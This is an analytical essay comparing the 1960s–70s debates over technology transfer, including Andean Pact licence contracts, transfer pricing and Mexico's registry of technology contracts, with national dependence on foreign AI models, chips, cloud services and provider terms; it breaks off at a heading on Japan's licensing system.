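# Lessons from earlier technology transfer debates for control over advanced AI

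## What technological dependence is, and why it has returned with AI

A country is technologically dependent when foreign firms or governments control the supply, price, terms or improvement of technology it relies on. Nearly every country is dependent to some degree, since few make their own aircraft engines and even fewer make advanced computer chips. Dependence becomes a political issue when a government realises that a foreign firm or ministry can change what the country's factories, hospitals or army can do.

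Between about 1950 and 1985 governments argued at length over technological dependence, mostly in relation to factories, patents and machinery. They usually discussed it as technology transfer, the passing of know-how, designs, equipment or rights of use from one firm or country to another, generally by sale. The argument returned in the 2020s over artificial intelligence (AI). After a summit in Paris in February 2025 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, said that "there is no such thing as happy vassalage". Chatham House, a London policy institute, counts dozens of countries with strategies for "sovereign AI", meaning programmes to gain national control over some or all of the models, data, computing power and rules on which their AI depends. The risk of losing access became real in June 2026, when an American developer withdrew its two most advanced models worldwide after an export order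 from Washington.

### The debate of the 1960s and 1970s

The economic argument came first. In *The Economic Development of Latin America and its principal problems*, the Argentine economist Raúl Prebisch (1950) divided the world into industrial "centres" and a "periphery" that sold them food and raw materials. He argued that the gains from technical progress had mostly stayed at the centre. This contradicted standard trade theory, which held that the periphery did not need factories because technical progress at the centre would make manufactured goods cheaper for everyone who imported them. The economist Hans Singer published a similar argument in the same month, May 1950. *The Origins and Interpretation of the Prebisch-Singer Thesis* (Toye and Toye, 2003) summarises their shared claim that, over the long run, a given quantity of raw materials exchanges for fewer and fewer manufactured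 goods. Prebisch's remedy was to industrialise, within limits. Raw-material exports still had to pay for imported machinery, and neighbouring countries that built the same industries would all end up with plants too small to be efficient.

Newly independent states took up the argument because they found that independence had left foreign ownership, patents and trade patterns largely unchanged. The Group of 77 dates its founding to 15 June 1964, when seventy-seven developing countries signed a joint declaration at the end of the first United Nations Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD), which Prebisch led as secretary-general. Julius Nyerere, the president of Tanzania, later told the group that its members were all "dependent—not interdependent—nations".

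By 1970 attention had moved from goods to knowledge. In *The Structure of Dependence*, the Brazilian economist Theotonio Dos Santos (1970) called an economy dependent when it can expand only as a reflection of another economy's expansion. He distinguished older kinds of dependence, produced by colonial trade and then by foreign investment in mines and plantations, from a postwar "technological-industrial" kind. In the postwar kind, multinational companies manufactured inside developing countries for the local market, using patented machines that they preferred to bring in as their own investment rather than sell. So a country could have the factories Prebisch wanted without controlling them. Dos Santos also made the much stronger claim that Latin America could not escape dependence without a qualitative change in its internal structures and external relations. South Korea's later rise makes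 that claim hard to accept for developing countries in general.

Constantine Vaitsos's 1970 paper, *Bargaining and the Distribution of Returns in the Purchase of Technology*, explains the price of technology by bargaining strength, without a theory of world capitalism. Selling know-how does not use it up, so a firm that has developed a process can supply it to one more buyer for almost nothing, or at most some tens of thousands of dollars for adaptation. Developing an alternative might cost the buyer millions, or be impossible. Any price between those two figures is better for both sides than no deal, so bargaining strength alone determines where in that range the price falls. The buyer bargains badly because judging what know-how is worth requires already knowing a good deal of it. Vaitsos found the results in Colombian contracts, which commonly required buyers to get materials from the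 seller and banned exports of the finished product.

If bargaining sets the price, a government can try to change the bargain. The journal issue that carried Vaitsos's paper opened with a call, reprinted in the STEPS Centre's *UNCTAD Intergovernmental Working Group on Technology Transfer*, for state action "to counteract the free play of economic forces". Four years later, soon after oil producers raised their prices, the United Nations General Assembly (1974) adopted a declaration and programme for a New International Economic Order. The programme's proposals included an international code of conduct on technology transfer and changes in commercial practice to stop sellers abusing their rights. The declaration also backed associations of raw-material producers.

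Several instruments from these years recur throughout the history that follows. Licensing codes regulated the terms and price of contracts for foreign technology. Reserved markets used tariffs, quotas or bans to keep foreign products out, so that domestic producers had customers while they learned. Capability building meant developing engineers, laboratories and firms that could use and improve the technology they bought. *Transfer of technology in LDCs* (less developed countries) (Singer, 1974) treated it as a precondition for transfer to work. Some governments bargained with something the supplier needed, such as oil, ore or access to a large market, or pooled their purchases and projects to gain bargaining power. Suppliers could refuse to sell, and their governments could impose export controls, which allow certain goods, software or knowledge to go abroad only with an official licence.

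### How an AI service reaches a user abroad

Suppose a clerk in a ministry in Nairobi asks an AI assistant to summarise a file. An application on the clerk's laptop sends the request to a model, which is a very large set of trained numbers (its parameters, or weights). The model runs in a data centre, probably in another country, on specialised chips made in a factory with highly specialised machines. Different suppliers control each of these layers, and the effects of a cut-off would be felt much sooner at some layers than at others.

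| Layer | Who holds it | What happens if the supplier stops |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-making tools | A few firms in the Netherlands, Japan and the United States; the Dutch firm ASML is the only commercial source of the machines that print the finest circuits | Existing factories run on, with growing trouble over parts and servicing; new ones stall |
| Chips | Mostly American designs, with manufacture in Taiwan and South Korea; China also designs and makes its own | Installed chips keep working until they wear out or fall too far behind |
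| Data centres | Mainly large American and Chinese cloud companies | Rented capacity can end at once; domestically owned capacity stays |
| Model | American firms sell access to closed models; Chinese firms publish many of the strongest open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download | Paid access can end at once; a downloaded copy keeps working but gets no updates |
| Application | Many firms, including local ones | A local firm can move to another model if it has designed for that |

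Computing power, or compute, is the most unevenly distributed layer. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) estimate in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the United States and China account for about ninety per cent of the compute used by frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Some companies also own more than one layer. Marciniak (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* that a company with its own cloud can reserve scarce processors for itself and build its own model into software that customers already use. The ministry may therefore change the application and still depend on the same supplier for the layers beneath it.

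Open-weight models reduce dependence on model developers, but not on the suppliers of the hardware needed to run them. Kimi K3, which the Chinese firm Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Storing them at one byte each takes 2.8 terabytes of memory, which in practice means specialised servers, and so chips from the same few makers. Upkeep can also bring dependence back. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, warn that a model that starts under national control can drift out of it through continuous updates and links to outside services. Meanwhile, companies sell "sovereign" clouds and models to customers worried about dependence. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) includes a warning that such offers can hide a continuing dependence on the United States.

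No country controls the whole AI supply chain. American developers need Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese factories, and Chatham House concludes that full self-sufficiency is out of reach even for the two AI superpowers. Nyerere's distinction between dependence and interdependence still helps. Two countries are interdependent when each can hurt the other about as quickly by cutting off supply. Losing Dutch machines would hurt the United States over years, as new factories stalled, while a foreign ministry can lose access to an American model in an afternoon.

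### Which states count as middle powers

In AI policy, a middle power is a state with real economic or diplomatic weight that does not host the leading AI developers, which rules out the United States and China. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, India, Canada, Australia and Brazil usually count. International-relations scholars have never agreed on a definition, and writers on AI also define the term differently. Some reserve it for the most advanced economies. Chatham House uses it for states that cannot compete with the two leaders but still aim to influence how AI develops.

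*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed definition of an AI middle power. A middle power has no frontier developer, so it cannot regulate how models are built, but its market, regional influence or rule-making gives it some leverage over how others deploy them. The twenty include Chile, Israel, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, Singapore, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates, as well as the European Union in its own right. France and Canada are borderline. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada both train general-purpose models, but outside estimates suggest that neither has trained one with more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold for a "frontier" model under Californian law. A single training run above that threshold could move either country out of the category.

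A label that covers both Kenya and Germany is little help in predicting what will happen to either. It also hides chokepoints, which are steps in a supply chain held by so few suppliers that they can cut off anyone who depends on them. Taiwan holds one, and the Netherlands, home of ASML, is on the list of twenty only as part of the European Union.

The sides also differ from those of the 1970s. Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria are still buyers of technology, but Britain, Germany and Japan have gone from sellers to buyers. When UNCTAD met in Santiago in 1972, Britain dismissed a proposed technology bank for developing countries as "non-sense", according to the STEPS Centre's *UNCTAD-III, Santiago*. Britain now seeks assured access to technology that it does not make. It has far more absorptive capacity (the skills and organisation needed to understand, use and improve technology from outside)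 than the Andean countries had when Vaitsos studied their contracts, so a lesson from Colombia in 1970 probably applies better to Peru than to Britain or Japan.

### Five questions about agency

Agency is a state's practical ability to act for itself in matters of technology. It can be broken down into five questions that apply as readily to a 1965 steel licence as to a language model today.

1. Can the state get the technology? This covers price and quality as well as bare access, since a supplier may sell last year's version and keep the current one at home.
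2. Can it keep the technology running after a cut-off? A ministry with a downloaded model on its own servers can, for as long as the servers last. A ministry with a subscription cannot.
3. Can it switch supplier? Vaitsos thought that most of the know-how developing countries needed in 1970 was on offer around the world, if buyers would only specify the parts they wanted instead of accepting a package. Buyers of frontier AI have a much shorter list.
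4. Can it regulate the technology's use at home? A government can forbid its hospitals to use a system without owning any part of it. This power is the most widely held of the five, though states often use it lightly: Schwab and colleagues found only 22 per cent of the relevant provisions in binding law.
5. Can it influence the supplier's decisions? These include who gets a new model first, what it will refuse to do and whether it stays on sale. A middle power faces companies that, in the words of Schwab and colleagues, "it cannot license or tax".

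It is tempting to add the answers up. Singh and Sengupta do something close to this when they score sovereignty as a weighted sum of control over data (*D*), compute (*C*), models (*M*) and norms (*N*):

S = w_D·D + w_C·C + w_M·M + w_N·N

Each term runs from 0 to 1 and the weights sum to 1. The formula is reasonable for dividing a budget, its intended purpose, but it can mislead as a measure of agency. With equal weights, a country with perfect control of its data and norms but none over compute or models scores 0.5, even though it would have nothing to run after a cut-off. Woodward and Rogoyski's split serves a different purpose but is more useful here. It separates training frontier models at the leaders' pace, which is beyond most states, from control over inference (running a trained model), deployment, data and governance, which most states can achieve. Domestic effort therefore helps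 most directly with the second and fourth questions in the list.

### The limits of arguing from history

Few governments ran a serious licensing regime or reserved a whole industry for domestic firms. Countries with good engineers and a large market were more likely to try these policies, and more likely to succeed at whatever they tried.

In the 1980s developing countries gave up collective self-reliance for strategies built on exports. This does not prove that self-reliance had failed, because any of several other causes might have ended the policy whatever its merits. In a history of the Group of 77, the United Nations (2014) points to the debt crisis that began in Mexico in 1982 and to accelerating globalisation. The same history describes a group with no permanent leadership or staff and with wide differences in wealth among its members.

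People remember the extreme cases best. Those who favour industrial policy cite South Korea, and those who oppose it cite Brazil's protected computer industry. A licensing office that got somewhat better terms on some contracts is easier to forget, though it may have been the more typical result.

Earlier cases are still useful for comparison if we compare mechanisms instead of outcomes. Marciniak's treatment of the telecommunications boom is a good model. Capital spending by listed American telecommunications companies rose from 47 billion dollars in 1995 to 121 billion in 2000 and fell to 49 billion in 2002, yet the fibre they had laid went on to carry the later internet. Whether AI data centres would be similarly useful after a crash depends on how long the asset lasts, and AI chips lose their value much faster than fibre does. Vaitsos's bargaining model needs the same check, because it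 assumes that supplying know-how once more costs the owner next to nothing. That is true of a licence to copy an AI model's weights, but not of an AI service, where every answer uses chips and electricity that could have served another customer.

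## How technology contracts left control with the seller

Vaitsos worked first from Colombian contracts. A year later, the secretariat of the Andean Pact, a common market of Bolivia, Chile, Colombia, Ecuador and Peru, used his evidence and reasoning in a wider study. It wrote the study for the Santiago conference of April 1972, and UNCTAD published it as *Policies relating to technology of the countries of the Andean Pact* (1971). The secretariat began by objecting to the word "transfer". People talk of buying and selling copper or television sets, not transferring them, and the secretariat wanted governments to look at know-how in the same way and ask what sets its price.

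### Why know-how has no natural price

The secretariat adopted Vaitsos's account, in which bargaining strength sets the price somewhere between the seller's small cost of supplying the know-how again and the buyer's much larger cost of developing an alternative. It also stressed that know-how rarely has its own price because it is usually sold as part of something else, such as a machine, a chemical ingredient or a complete plant.

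Suppose a Colombian firm wants a process for making a synthetic fibre. The foreign owner would spend $50,000 adapting it to local conditions, and that is the floor. Developing an equivalent would cost the Colombian firm $3 million, which is less than the process is worth to it, so $3 million is the ceiling. If F is the floor, C the ceiling and s the share of the gap that the seller wins, the price is

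P = F + s(C − F)

The share s depends on things like which side knows more and which can wait longer. The figures below are invented, and each row after the first changes one thing.

| Situation | Ceiling | Seller's share | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier | $3,000,000 | 80% | $2,410,000 |
| A second supplier offers an equivalent for $800,000, and the buyer would spend $100,000 finding and testing it | $900,000 | 80% | $730,000 |
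| A national laboratory has done part of the work, and finishing it would cost $1.2 million | $1,200,000 | 80% | $970,000 |
| One supplier, but a government negotiates for the buyer | $3,000,000 | 50% | $1,525,000 |

Having a second supplier lowers the price most, and the table probably understates the effect. The rival could also accept a low price, so if the two firms really competed, they would bid the price down towards the cost of adaptation.

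The laboratory is less clearly worth its cost. The firm still buys abroad, but it pays $1.44 million less because it could now walk away. If the laboratory's work cost what it would have cost the firm, the country spent $1.8 million to save $1.44 million. Whenever s is below 1, a domestic alternative that serves only as a threat costs more than it saves on a single contract. It becomes worthwhile when several buyers can use the same threat, or when the engineers use what they learned in other work.

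In the last row, the ceiling stays the same and the buyer's side gets more of the gap. Andean governments had taken that approach in December 1970 with Decision 24, their common rules on foreign investment and technology.

Some technologies were available from more than one supplier. The secretariat cited research on petrochemicals which found that, at the stage when sellers were most likely to license a process to developing countries, the original producers accounted for 1 per cent of the licensing, producers that had followed them into the market for 52 per cent and engineering firms for 47 per cent. Other research found that Indonesian firms could have bought the technology that foreign investors brought to their country if they had searched the world market properly.

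Buyers often did not search for alternatives, because searching cost money and buying a complete package from one source was easier. Sellers also kept rivals out by licensing patents to one another and dividing up markets, a practice the secretariat regarded as common, especially for small countries. A patent also gave its owner the legal right to stop anyone else from making the product in a country, even if the patent was not used there. Of 3,513 patents that the secretariat's researchers examined in Colombia, ten were in use.

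Chile made payments abroad for royalties, profits and ingredients under 399 technology contracts. In each of eleven industries, one to three countries received at least 89 per cent of the money. The countries that sold Chile the most licences also invested and lent the most there, in nearly the same order.

### What 451 contracts contained

The secretariat collected 451 contracts from the five countries. Of the 247 from Bolivia, Colombia, Ecuador and Peru that had information about exports, 200 (81 per cent) banned exports outright and 12 allowed them only to certain places. In Chile, 117 of 162 contracts (72 per cent) banned exports outright, rising to 92 per cent where the buyer was a locally owned firm. A foreign parent hardly needs such a clause, since it can tell its subsidiary where to sell.

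These bans were in force while the five governments were opening their markets to one another. A tariff cut between Colombia and Peru does not help a Colombian firm whose licence forbids it to sell in Peru. The secretariat argued only that a firm with no right to export never starts learning how. It did not claim that the firms would otherwise have exported, since they also had to be good enough to compete.

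In the four countries other than Chile, more than two thirds of the contracts with information on this point required the buyer to get ingredients or machinery from the source of the know-how. Of Bolivia's 35 contracts, 28 gave the seller control over quality, 22 tied any additional know-how to the existing contract, 11 barred the buyer from making or selling similar products, and five sent disputes to courts in the seller's country. In Peru, 66 of 89 contracts controlled how much the buyer could sell. The secretariat wrote that enough of these clauses together leave the buyer with only one basic decision, whether to sign.

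Buyers of very different sizes ended up with much the same terms. A fairly large firm in Medellín seemed to do little better than a smaller one in Cochabamba, and the secretariat suspected that there was a "critical" level of bargaining power, which depended partly on government policy. It also noted that such clauses broke competition law in the sellers' own countries. In practice, American and European law protected buyers there but was not applied to contracts in Lima.

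More than 95 per cent of the royalties in the contracts were a percentage of sales. At a 5 per cent royalty, a product that sells for $100 earns the seller $5. If a tariff lets the local price rise to $150, the seller earns $7.50 for the same know-how. Governments that protected an industry to make it independent therefore also raised the fee it paid abroad.

### Profit hidden in the price of ingredients

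Tied purchases gave the seller a second way to charge the buyer. The clearest case is a foreign company that owns the buyer. A parent that sells ingredients to its subsidiary can choose the price, called the transfer price. Say a Colombian subsidiary sells a batch of pills for $100, spends $40 on local costs and uses an ingredient that would cost $20 on the open market. At that price, it earns $40, which Colombia can tax. If the parent charges $51 for the ingredient, the subsidiary earns $9, and the other $31 becomes the parent's income abroad.

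The secretariat measured the practice with a simple ratio:

overpricing (%) = 100 × (price paid in the Andean country − price in other world markets) ÷ price in other world markets

Both prices exclude international freight and insurance. The $51 ingredient was overpriced by 155 per cent, which is the weighted average the secretariat reported for imports by foreign-owned drug firms in Colombia. Nationally owned drug firms overpaid by 19 per cent. Drugs were an extreme case. In Colombia's rubber industry, overpricing averaged 40 per cent for foreign subsidiaries and zero for national firms, and smaller samples in chemicals gave 20 to 25 per cent.

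Of every $29 in returns from the foreign-owned drug firms, $24 came from overpricing ingredients, $4 from royalties and $1 from declared profit. A government that halved the royalties would have affected about 7 per cent of the total. The parent company's choice among these channels depended on taxes and tariffs. A high profit tax in the host country encouraged the parent to take money out before declaring it as profit. A tariff on the ingredients made overpricing them more expensive, which encouraged the parent to rely more on royalties.

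The secretariat acknowledged the weaknesses of its measure. The ratio compares one price with another and leaves out costs, so it does not measure how much a company earned. It works for standard goods such as rubber or an electronic component with a fixed specification. For products that differ from maker to maker, the secretariat thought such estimates extremely difficult and "probably meaningless". Where a cartel fixes prices everywhere, the world price cannot serve as a benchmark. The drug samples from Chile and Peru were also smaller than the Colombian one.

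A drug company could also argue that research has to be funded, and that a subsidiary may contribute by paying a high price for an ingredient. The secretariat came close to accepting this argument when it asked how a company should divide its overheads between countries. The choice of comparison market also matters, because a patent holder's prices will look high beside those in any country where copying is legal.

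These objections seriously weaken the 155 per cent figure as a measure of excess profit. They cast less doubt on the difference between foreign-owned and national firms, although the two groups may have been importing different things. The tax office's problem also remains, because most of the return on the technology was going through a channel that royalty statistics did not cover.

### Reading AI contracts the same way

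AI providers publish their standard terms, so anyone can read them much as the secretariat read licences. OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, sells to organisations under a services agreement. Under the May 2025 version (a newer one took effect in January 2026), the customer owns whatever the model produces for it but may not use that output to develop models that compete with OpenAI's. OpenAI's older *Business Terms* listed the exceptions. A customer could train tools that sort or label data, if it did not distribute them, and could adapt OpenAI's own models. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms*, which cover business use of the Claude models, also forbid customers to use the service to build a competing product or train a competing model.

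These bans closely resemble the clause in the 11 Bolivian contracts against making similar products. In both cases, the buyer may use the technology for almost any purpose except becoming independent of the seller. Providers may have trouble enforcing the bans, because buyers can use a model's outputs to copy it.

The export ban has no close counterpart in AI service terms. OpenAI's agreement lets a customer build the model into its own software and offer that software to users, so a firm in Nairobi can sell abroad what it makes with the service. The geographic limits apply instead to where a customer may use the service. Anthropic's consumer terms limit use to the countries and regions it supports, and OpenAI's older terms ruled out use in any country under an American embargo.

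Tied purchase, by contrast, is built into the way companies sell closed models. The weights stay with the provider, so anyone who wants to use the model must also pay for time on the provider's chips. The bill combines the two, so the customer cannot tell how much is for know-how. Open-weight models separate the two charges, because any company with suitable machines can run one. The price of running a comparable open model could therefore serve as the "other world markets" price in the secretariat's ratio. The secretariat's caveat would still apply in full, because a closed model and an open one are seldom the same product.

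An AI provider also has a kind of control that few licensors had in 1970, the power to change or end the service while the customer is using it. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement:

- OpenAI may update the service from time to time. If an update materially reduces what the service does, the customer has five business days from OpenAI's notice to decide to leave, and must then give thirty days' notice.
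- New list prices take effect fourteen days after OpenAI posts them.
- OpenAI may limit or suspend access if the law requires it, if the customer breaks the rules or if there is a security emergency, and where necessary it may do so without warning.
- When the agreement ends, the customer's rights end immediately.

Anthropic's grounds for suspending service are wider in one respect. ConductAtlas, which keeps records of companies' terms, quotes a clause that lets Anthropic suspend a customer's access if serving that customer would become materially more expensive, or if one of Anthropic's vendors cuts Anthropic off. The clause also rules out any liability for the customer's losses. A hospital could therefore lose service because a cloud company with which it has no contract cut off Anthropic.

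When the American government ordered a developer to restrict its models in June 2026, foreign customers lost access. This was within the ordinary terms of contracts like these, which typically allow suspension when it is "required by law." A Bolivian factory in a dispute with its licensor might lose the legal right to use a process, but its engineers still knew how the process worked. An AI customer that loses access keeps its old outputs and any software it built around the model, but not the model itself.

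Today's buyer is much better off on one of Vaitsos's points. In 1970 a buyer could not judge know-how without already having it, but a ministry can now try five models on its own files in a week, for very little money, before it commits to any of them. It still cannot find out in advance what the price will be next year, whether the provider will still serve its country, or how the model will behave after an update. The buyer's uncertainty has shifted from the product to the seller's later conduct, which a contract could in principle address.

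Large buyers can negotiate some terms, and OpenAI's agreement leaves prices and duration to an individual order form. But OpenAI's *Service terms*, last updated on 13 November 2026, override a customer's own agreement where the two conflict.

### Chips, cloud and models in one package

The Andean secretariat worried about packages because they removed competition for each part. A firm that took its know-how, capital and machinery from one source never found out what another supplier would charge for the machinery. The American government promotes AI packages under an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025. To carry out the order, the government published a call for proposals (Federal Register, 2026) asking companies to form consortia that could supply all five layers of an AI system: hardware and cloud services, data pipelines, models, security, and applications. One stated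 aim was to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries.

The conditions favour American suppliers. An American company must lead each consortium. The Commerce Department presumes that the hardware qualifies if at least 51 per cent of its value is American, though it may accept less. Americans must own at least 51 per cent of the company that holds the rights to the model. An open-weight model is exempt from this ownership rule if an American-owned firm deploys and supports it, unless its developer comes from a "country of concern" such as China. That excludes many of the strongest open-weight models, which would otherwise be the obvious second source. The exclusion binds the exporters, so a buyer can still run a Chinese model outside the package.

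The call also contains a clause that closely resembles the old territorial clause. In exceptional cases a foreign company may provide the models or the largest part of the hardware, as a "National Champion Enterprise", but only in packages for its home country. A French developer could supply the model in a package for France but not for Morocco. It could still sell in Morocco on its own, without the American government's backing.

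Companies sent in 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). In November the Commerce Department chose the first 33 packages for a "menu" that its diplomats will offer abroad. The programme now uses "SI", for super intelligence, in place of "AI". *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes one package, in which Salesforce, a business-software company, offers its own cloud architecture, data management from Informatica, and AI agents that run on Salesforce's models or other companies'. Packages on the menu get quicker export-control reviews and priority in referrals for federal finance.

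This differs from a tie-in of the 1970 kind because a buyer may take only some of the five layers, though a consortium must be able to supply them all. In the second phase, which opened for applications on 30 November, the U.S. Department of Commerce asks a consortium to cover only the layers that a particular deal needs. With 33 packages on offer, the consortia also compete with one another.

The AI exports programme may have little effect. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) urges the administration to use it as economic statecraft instead of approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. Any real pressure on buyers is most likely to come from the export-licence queue. If chips reach buyers of a designated package sooner than buyers who assemble their own system, the package has an advantage unrelated to its quality, which no private seller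 in 1970 could have offered. Under the programme's call, packages receive only priority in the review, with no guarantee of a licence.

### Where competition protects the buyer

In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht separates three risks for countries that import AI: the supplier may keep raising its prices, ration supply when computing power is short, or cut the country off. Leicht, who has co-written a proposal for promoting American AI exports to allies, thinks competition deals well with the risk of rising prices, provided buyers avoid being locked in to one vendor.

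Lock-in lets a supplier charge more than a rival for an equally good model. Suppose a ministry pays $1 million a year for a model, a rival offers one just as good for $900,000, and switching would cost $200,000 in testing and rewritten software. Over a one-year contract, the current supplier can charge up to $1.1 million before the ministry would save money by switching. If the ministry had built its software so that models were interchangeable, and switching cost only $20,000, the limit would be $920,000.

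All this assumes that the rival's model is as good. If it is worse, the supplier can also charge for the frontier premium, the gap in usefulness between the best AI systems and open or cheap alternatives. For summarising files, the premium is probably close to nothing. For defending a power grid against attackers who use the best models, it could exceed the whole bill. The ministry would then be nearly back in the first row of the table, with one supplier and a high ceiling on the price.

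Competition helps buyers less when computing power is scarce. The lowest price an AI provider will accept is what another customer would pay for the same chips, and in a shortage that price can rise quickly for every provider at once. Leicht compares the danger to dealing with an oil cartel and adds that nobody can stockpile AI capability. The best protection he can suggest is to buy from providers in several places and to own some computing capacity at home, which is expensive.

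A second American provider gives a buyer little protection against a cut-off. OpenAI and Anthropic compete on price and quality, but both can suspend service when the law forbids them to provide it, and both answer to the same government. Their contracts contain similar clauses, much as the Andean secretariat found similar clauses in contracts with different buyers. To guard against a cut-off, a buyer needs a model it has already downloaded or a developer under another government. Leicht proposes that European allies might keep a company such as France's Mistral viable as a joint fallback, even though he expects it to stay behind the frontier. He also warns governments against forcing their own firms and offices to use the weaker product to keep it alive. Such a fallback has the same economics as the Colombian laboratory, and the cost is easier to justify when several countries share it.

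## Laws that screened technology licences

Competition does little to protect buyers when every supplier asks for the same clauses, so governments began to review technology contracts themselves. At first they mostly wanted to save foreign currency. A firm that needed dollars to pay a royalty had to apply for them, and officials could ask to see what it was paying for. *Legislative and Institutional System for Foreign Technology Transfer* (Valeiras, 1974), written by the director of Argentina's registry of technology contracts, describes how the purpose then widened to improving the terms of the deal and protecting local research. By late 1974, India and Japan had been screening contracts for some years, and many countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America were doing so too.

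### A contract's path through the Mexican registry

Mexico's law took effect on 29 January 1973. Aguilar, the director of the registry, reported on the law's first fourteen months and printed its full text in *Mexican Law of Technology Transfer and Its Impact on the National Economy* (1974).

A Mexican firm that licensed a process or trademark from an American company had sixty days after signing to file the contract with the Ministry of Industry and Commerce, which ran the registry. If it filed later, the registration took effect only from the day of filing. The same duty applied to contracts for engineering plans, technical assistance and management services, but not to contracts for repairs or to the assembly plants along the border with the United States.

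Mexico had no exchange controls with which the registry could block the royalty, so the law made an unregistered contract void. Neither side could enforce it in a Mexican court, and the Mexican firm lost its claim to state incentives for industry. The American company therefore had its own reason to want the contract registered, and the law allowed it to apply for registration.

Officials then had ninety days to examine the legal, technical and economic aspects of the contract. If they missed the deadline, the ministry had to register the contract. They compared the royalty with payments for similar products in Mexico and abroad, and with what the same companies had agreed elsewhere. They allowed an independent supplier to charge about 1 per cent of sales for a trademark, but nothing when the Mexican firm was the supplier's wholly owned subsidiary. They also asked how long the buyer would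 need help. A firm needs to absorb a set of drawings only once, so in principle the registry refused to let a supplier charge for them year after year.

The law listed fourteen grounds for refusal, and the ministry could make exceptions to eight of them if the technology was of special interest to the country. The right-hand column shows how often each ground appeared in the 274 refusals that Aguilar tabulated. Many contracts broke several rules.

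| Ground for refusal | Exception possible? | Share of refusals |
|---|---|---|
| The same technology is freely available in Mexico | No | 1% |
| The price is out of proportion or a burden on the economy | Yes | 82% |
| The supplier can interfere in the buyer's management | Yes | 8% |
| The buyer must hand over its own patents or improvements | No | 26% |
| The contract limits the buyer's research | No | 28% |
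| The buyer must get equipment or materials from one source | Yes | 16% |
| The contract restricts exports against Mexico's interest | No | 26% |
| The buyer may not use complementary technology | Yes | 3% |
| The buyer must sell its output only to the supplier | Yes | 1% |
| The buyer must permanently employ the supplier's staff | Yes | under 1% |
| The supplier limits output or sets sale prices | Yes | 39% |
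| The supplier becomes exclusive sales agent in Mexico | Yes | 1% |
| The term is unreasonably long, or over ten years | No | 41% |
| Foreign courts settle disputes | No | 20% |

The government could therefore accept too high a price for technology it badly wanted, but it could not approve a licence that took away a firm's right to do research. The registry applied even the six strict grounds with some flexibility. It accepted a limit on exports to countries where the supplier had already given another company exclusive rights, because it did not think this harmed Mexico's interest.

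A firm that received a refusal had eight days to ask the ministry to reconsider. The ministry then had 45 days from the end of the evidence stage to answer, and if it did not, the request was decided in the firm's favour. Most of the useful work seems to have happened outside this procedure, when officials talked to the parties before they filed, sometimes before they signed, and again after a refusal.

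By 1 April 1974 companies had presented 5,538 contracts. They submitted 1,426 for registration and the other 4,112, mostly older agreements, for information only. The registry had evaluated 857 and decided against 37.6 per cent of them. (That would be 322 contracts, but Aguilar's table covers only 274, and he did not explain why.) Parties appealed in 157 cases and succeeded in 15. They had much more success renegotiating with the supplier. About 130 contracts the registry first rejected came back in a form it could accept. In a few cases the buyer gave up on the deal.

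The refusals also show what the officials could and could not judge. They objected to the price in 225 cases, a judgment that required comparing contracts. They found only three cases in which the buyer could have got the same technology freely in Mexico. Such cases may have been rare, but a registry has to know the country's laboratories and engineering firms very well to find them, and this one was a year old.

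### The Andean code and its retreat

The Andean Pact linked the review of licences to control over foreign investment. *Decision 24* (1970), issued by the pact's commission, the Comisión del Acuerdo de Cartagena, required each member to review every contract for foreign technology and decide whether to approve it. Contracts had to price each element separately, to address the package problem. Officials had to estimate what the technology would contribute, for instance from its likely profits. They could not approve clauses that tied the buyer to particular suppliers, fixed resale prices or forced the buyer to hand over improvements. Members could accept export restrictions in exceptional cases, but never on trade within the region.

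Two rules targeted multinational companies. A subsidiary could not pay royalties to its parent or deduct them from its taxable profit, and a foreign investor could normally send home each year no more than 14 per cent of what it had invested. If a subsidiary with $10 million of registered capital earned $2.5 million, it could send its parent $1.4 million and had to keep the other $1.1 million. The parent could still extract that money by charging the subsidiary more for ingredients. The pact's governing commission foresaw this and told each country to monitor the prices of inputs bought from suppliers of technology or capital.

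Foreign companies also had to sell shares to local investors. A new one in Colombia, Chile or Peru had to offer 15 per cent by the time it started production, 30 per cent a third of the way through the agreed period and 45 per cent at two thirds. Local investors had to hold a majority within fifteen years, or twenty in Bolivia and Ecuador. Companies already in the region had to sell shares only if they wanted to trade their products duty-free among the members. The governments were in effect making local ownership a condition of access to a common market that none of them could have offered alone. They also agreed to tell one another what terms they had accepted, so that a supplier could not easily play one government against another.

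Chile, a founding member of the Andean Pact, left in 1976. Sáez (2023) attributes this to trade policy, because the military government that took power in 1973 had begun cutting tariffs within four months and no longer fitted into a protected regional market. The news agency IPS, citing unnamed people close to the talks, reported that the formal reason was Decision 24, the pact's common code on foreign investment and technology licences. The accounts are compatible. A government that wants foreign capital quickly can gain by offering looser terms than its neighbours, so a common code gives it a reason to leave.

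The remaining members loosened the code twice, through the Comisión del Acuerdo de Cartagena's *Decision 220* (1987) and Decision 291 of 1991 (published in English by the World Intellectual Property Organization).

| | Decision 24 (1970) | Decision 220 (1987) | Decision 291 (1991) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royalties from subsidiary to parent | Banned | Possible case by case | Possible case by case |
| Profit sent abroad each year | Normally up to 14% of the investment | 20%, or more if the country agreed | No common limit |
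| Sale of a majority to local investors | Within 15 or 20 years | Within 30 or 37 years, for companies wanting duty-free regional trade | No common requirement; companies could ask to drop earlier agreements |
| Technology contracts | Approval, with a list of banned clauses | Review, with the same list | Registration; members "may bear in mind" the list |

By 1991 the members described their aim as removing obstacles to foreign investment. Only the rule against export restrictions remained largely in force.

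### Japan's licensing system

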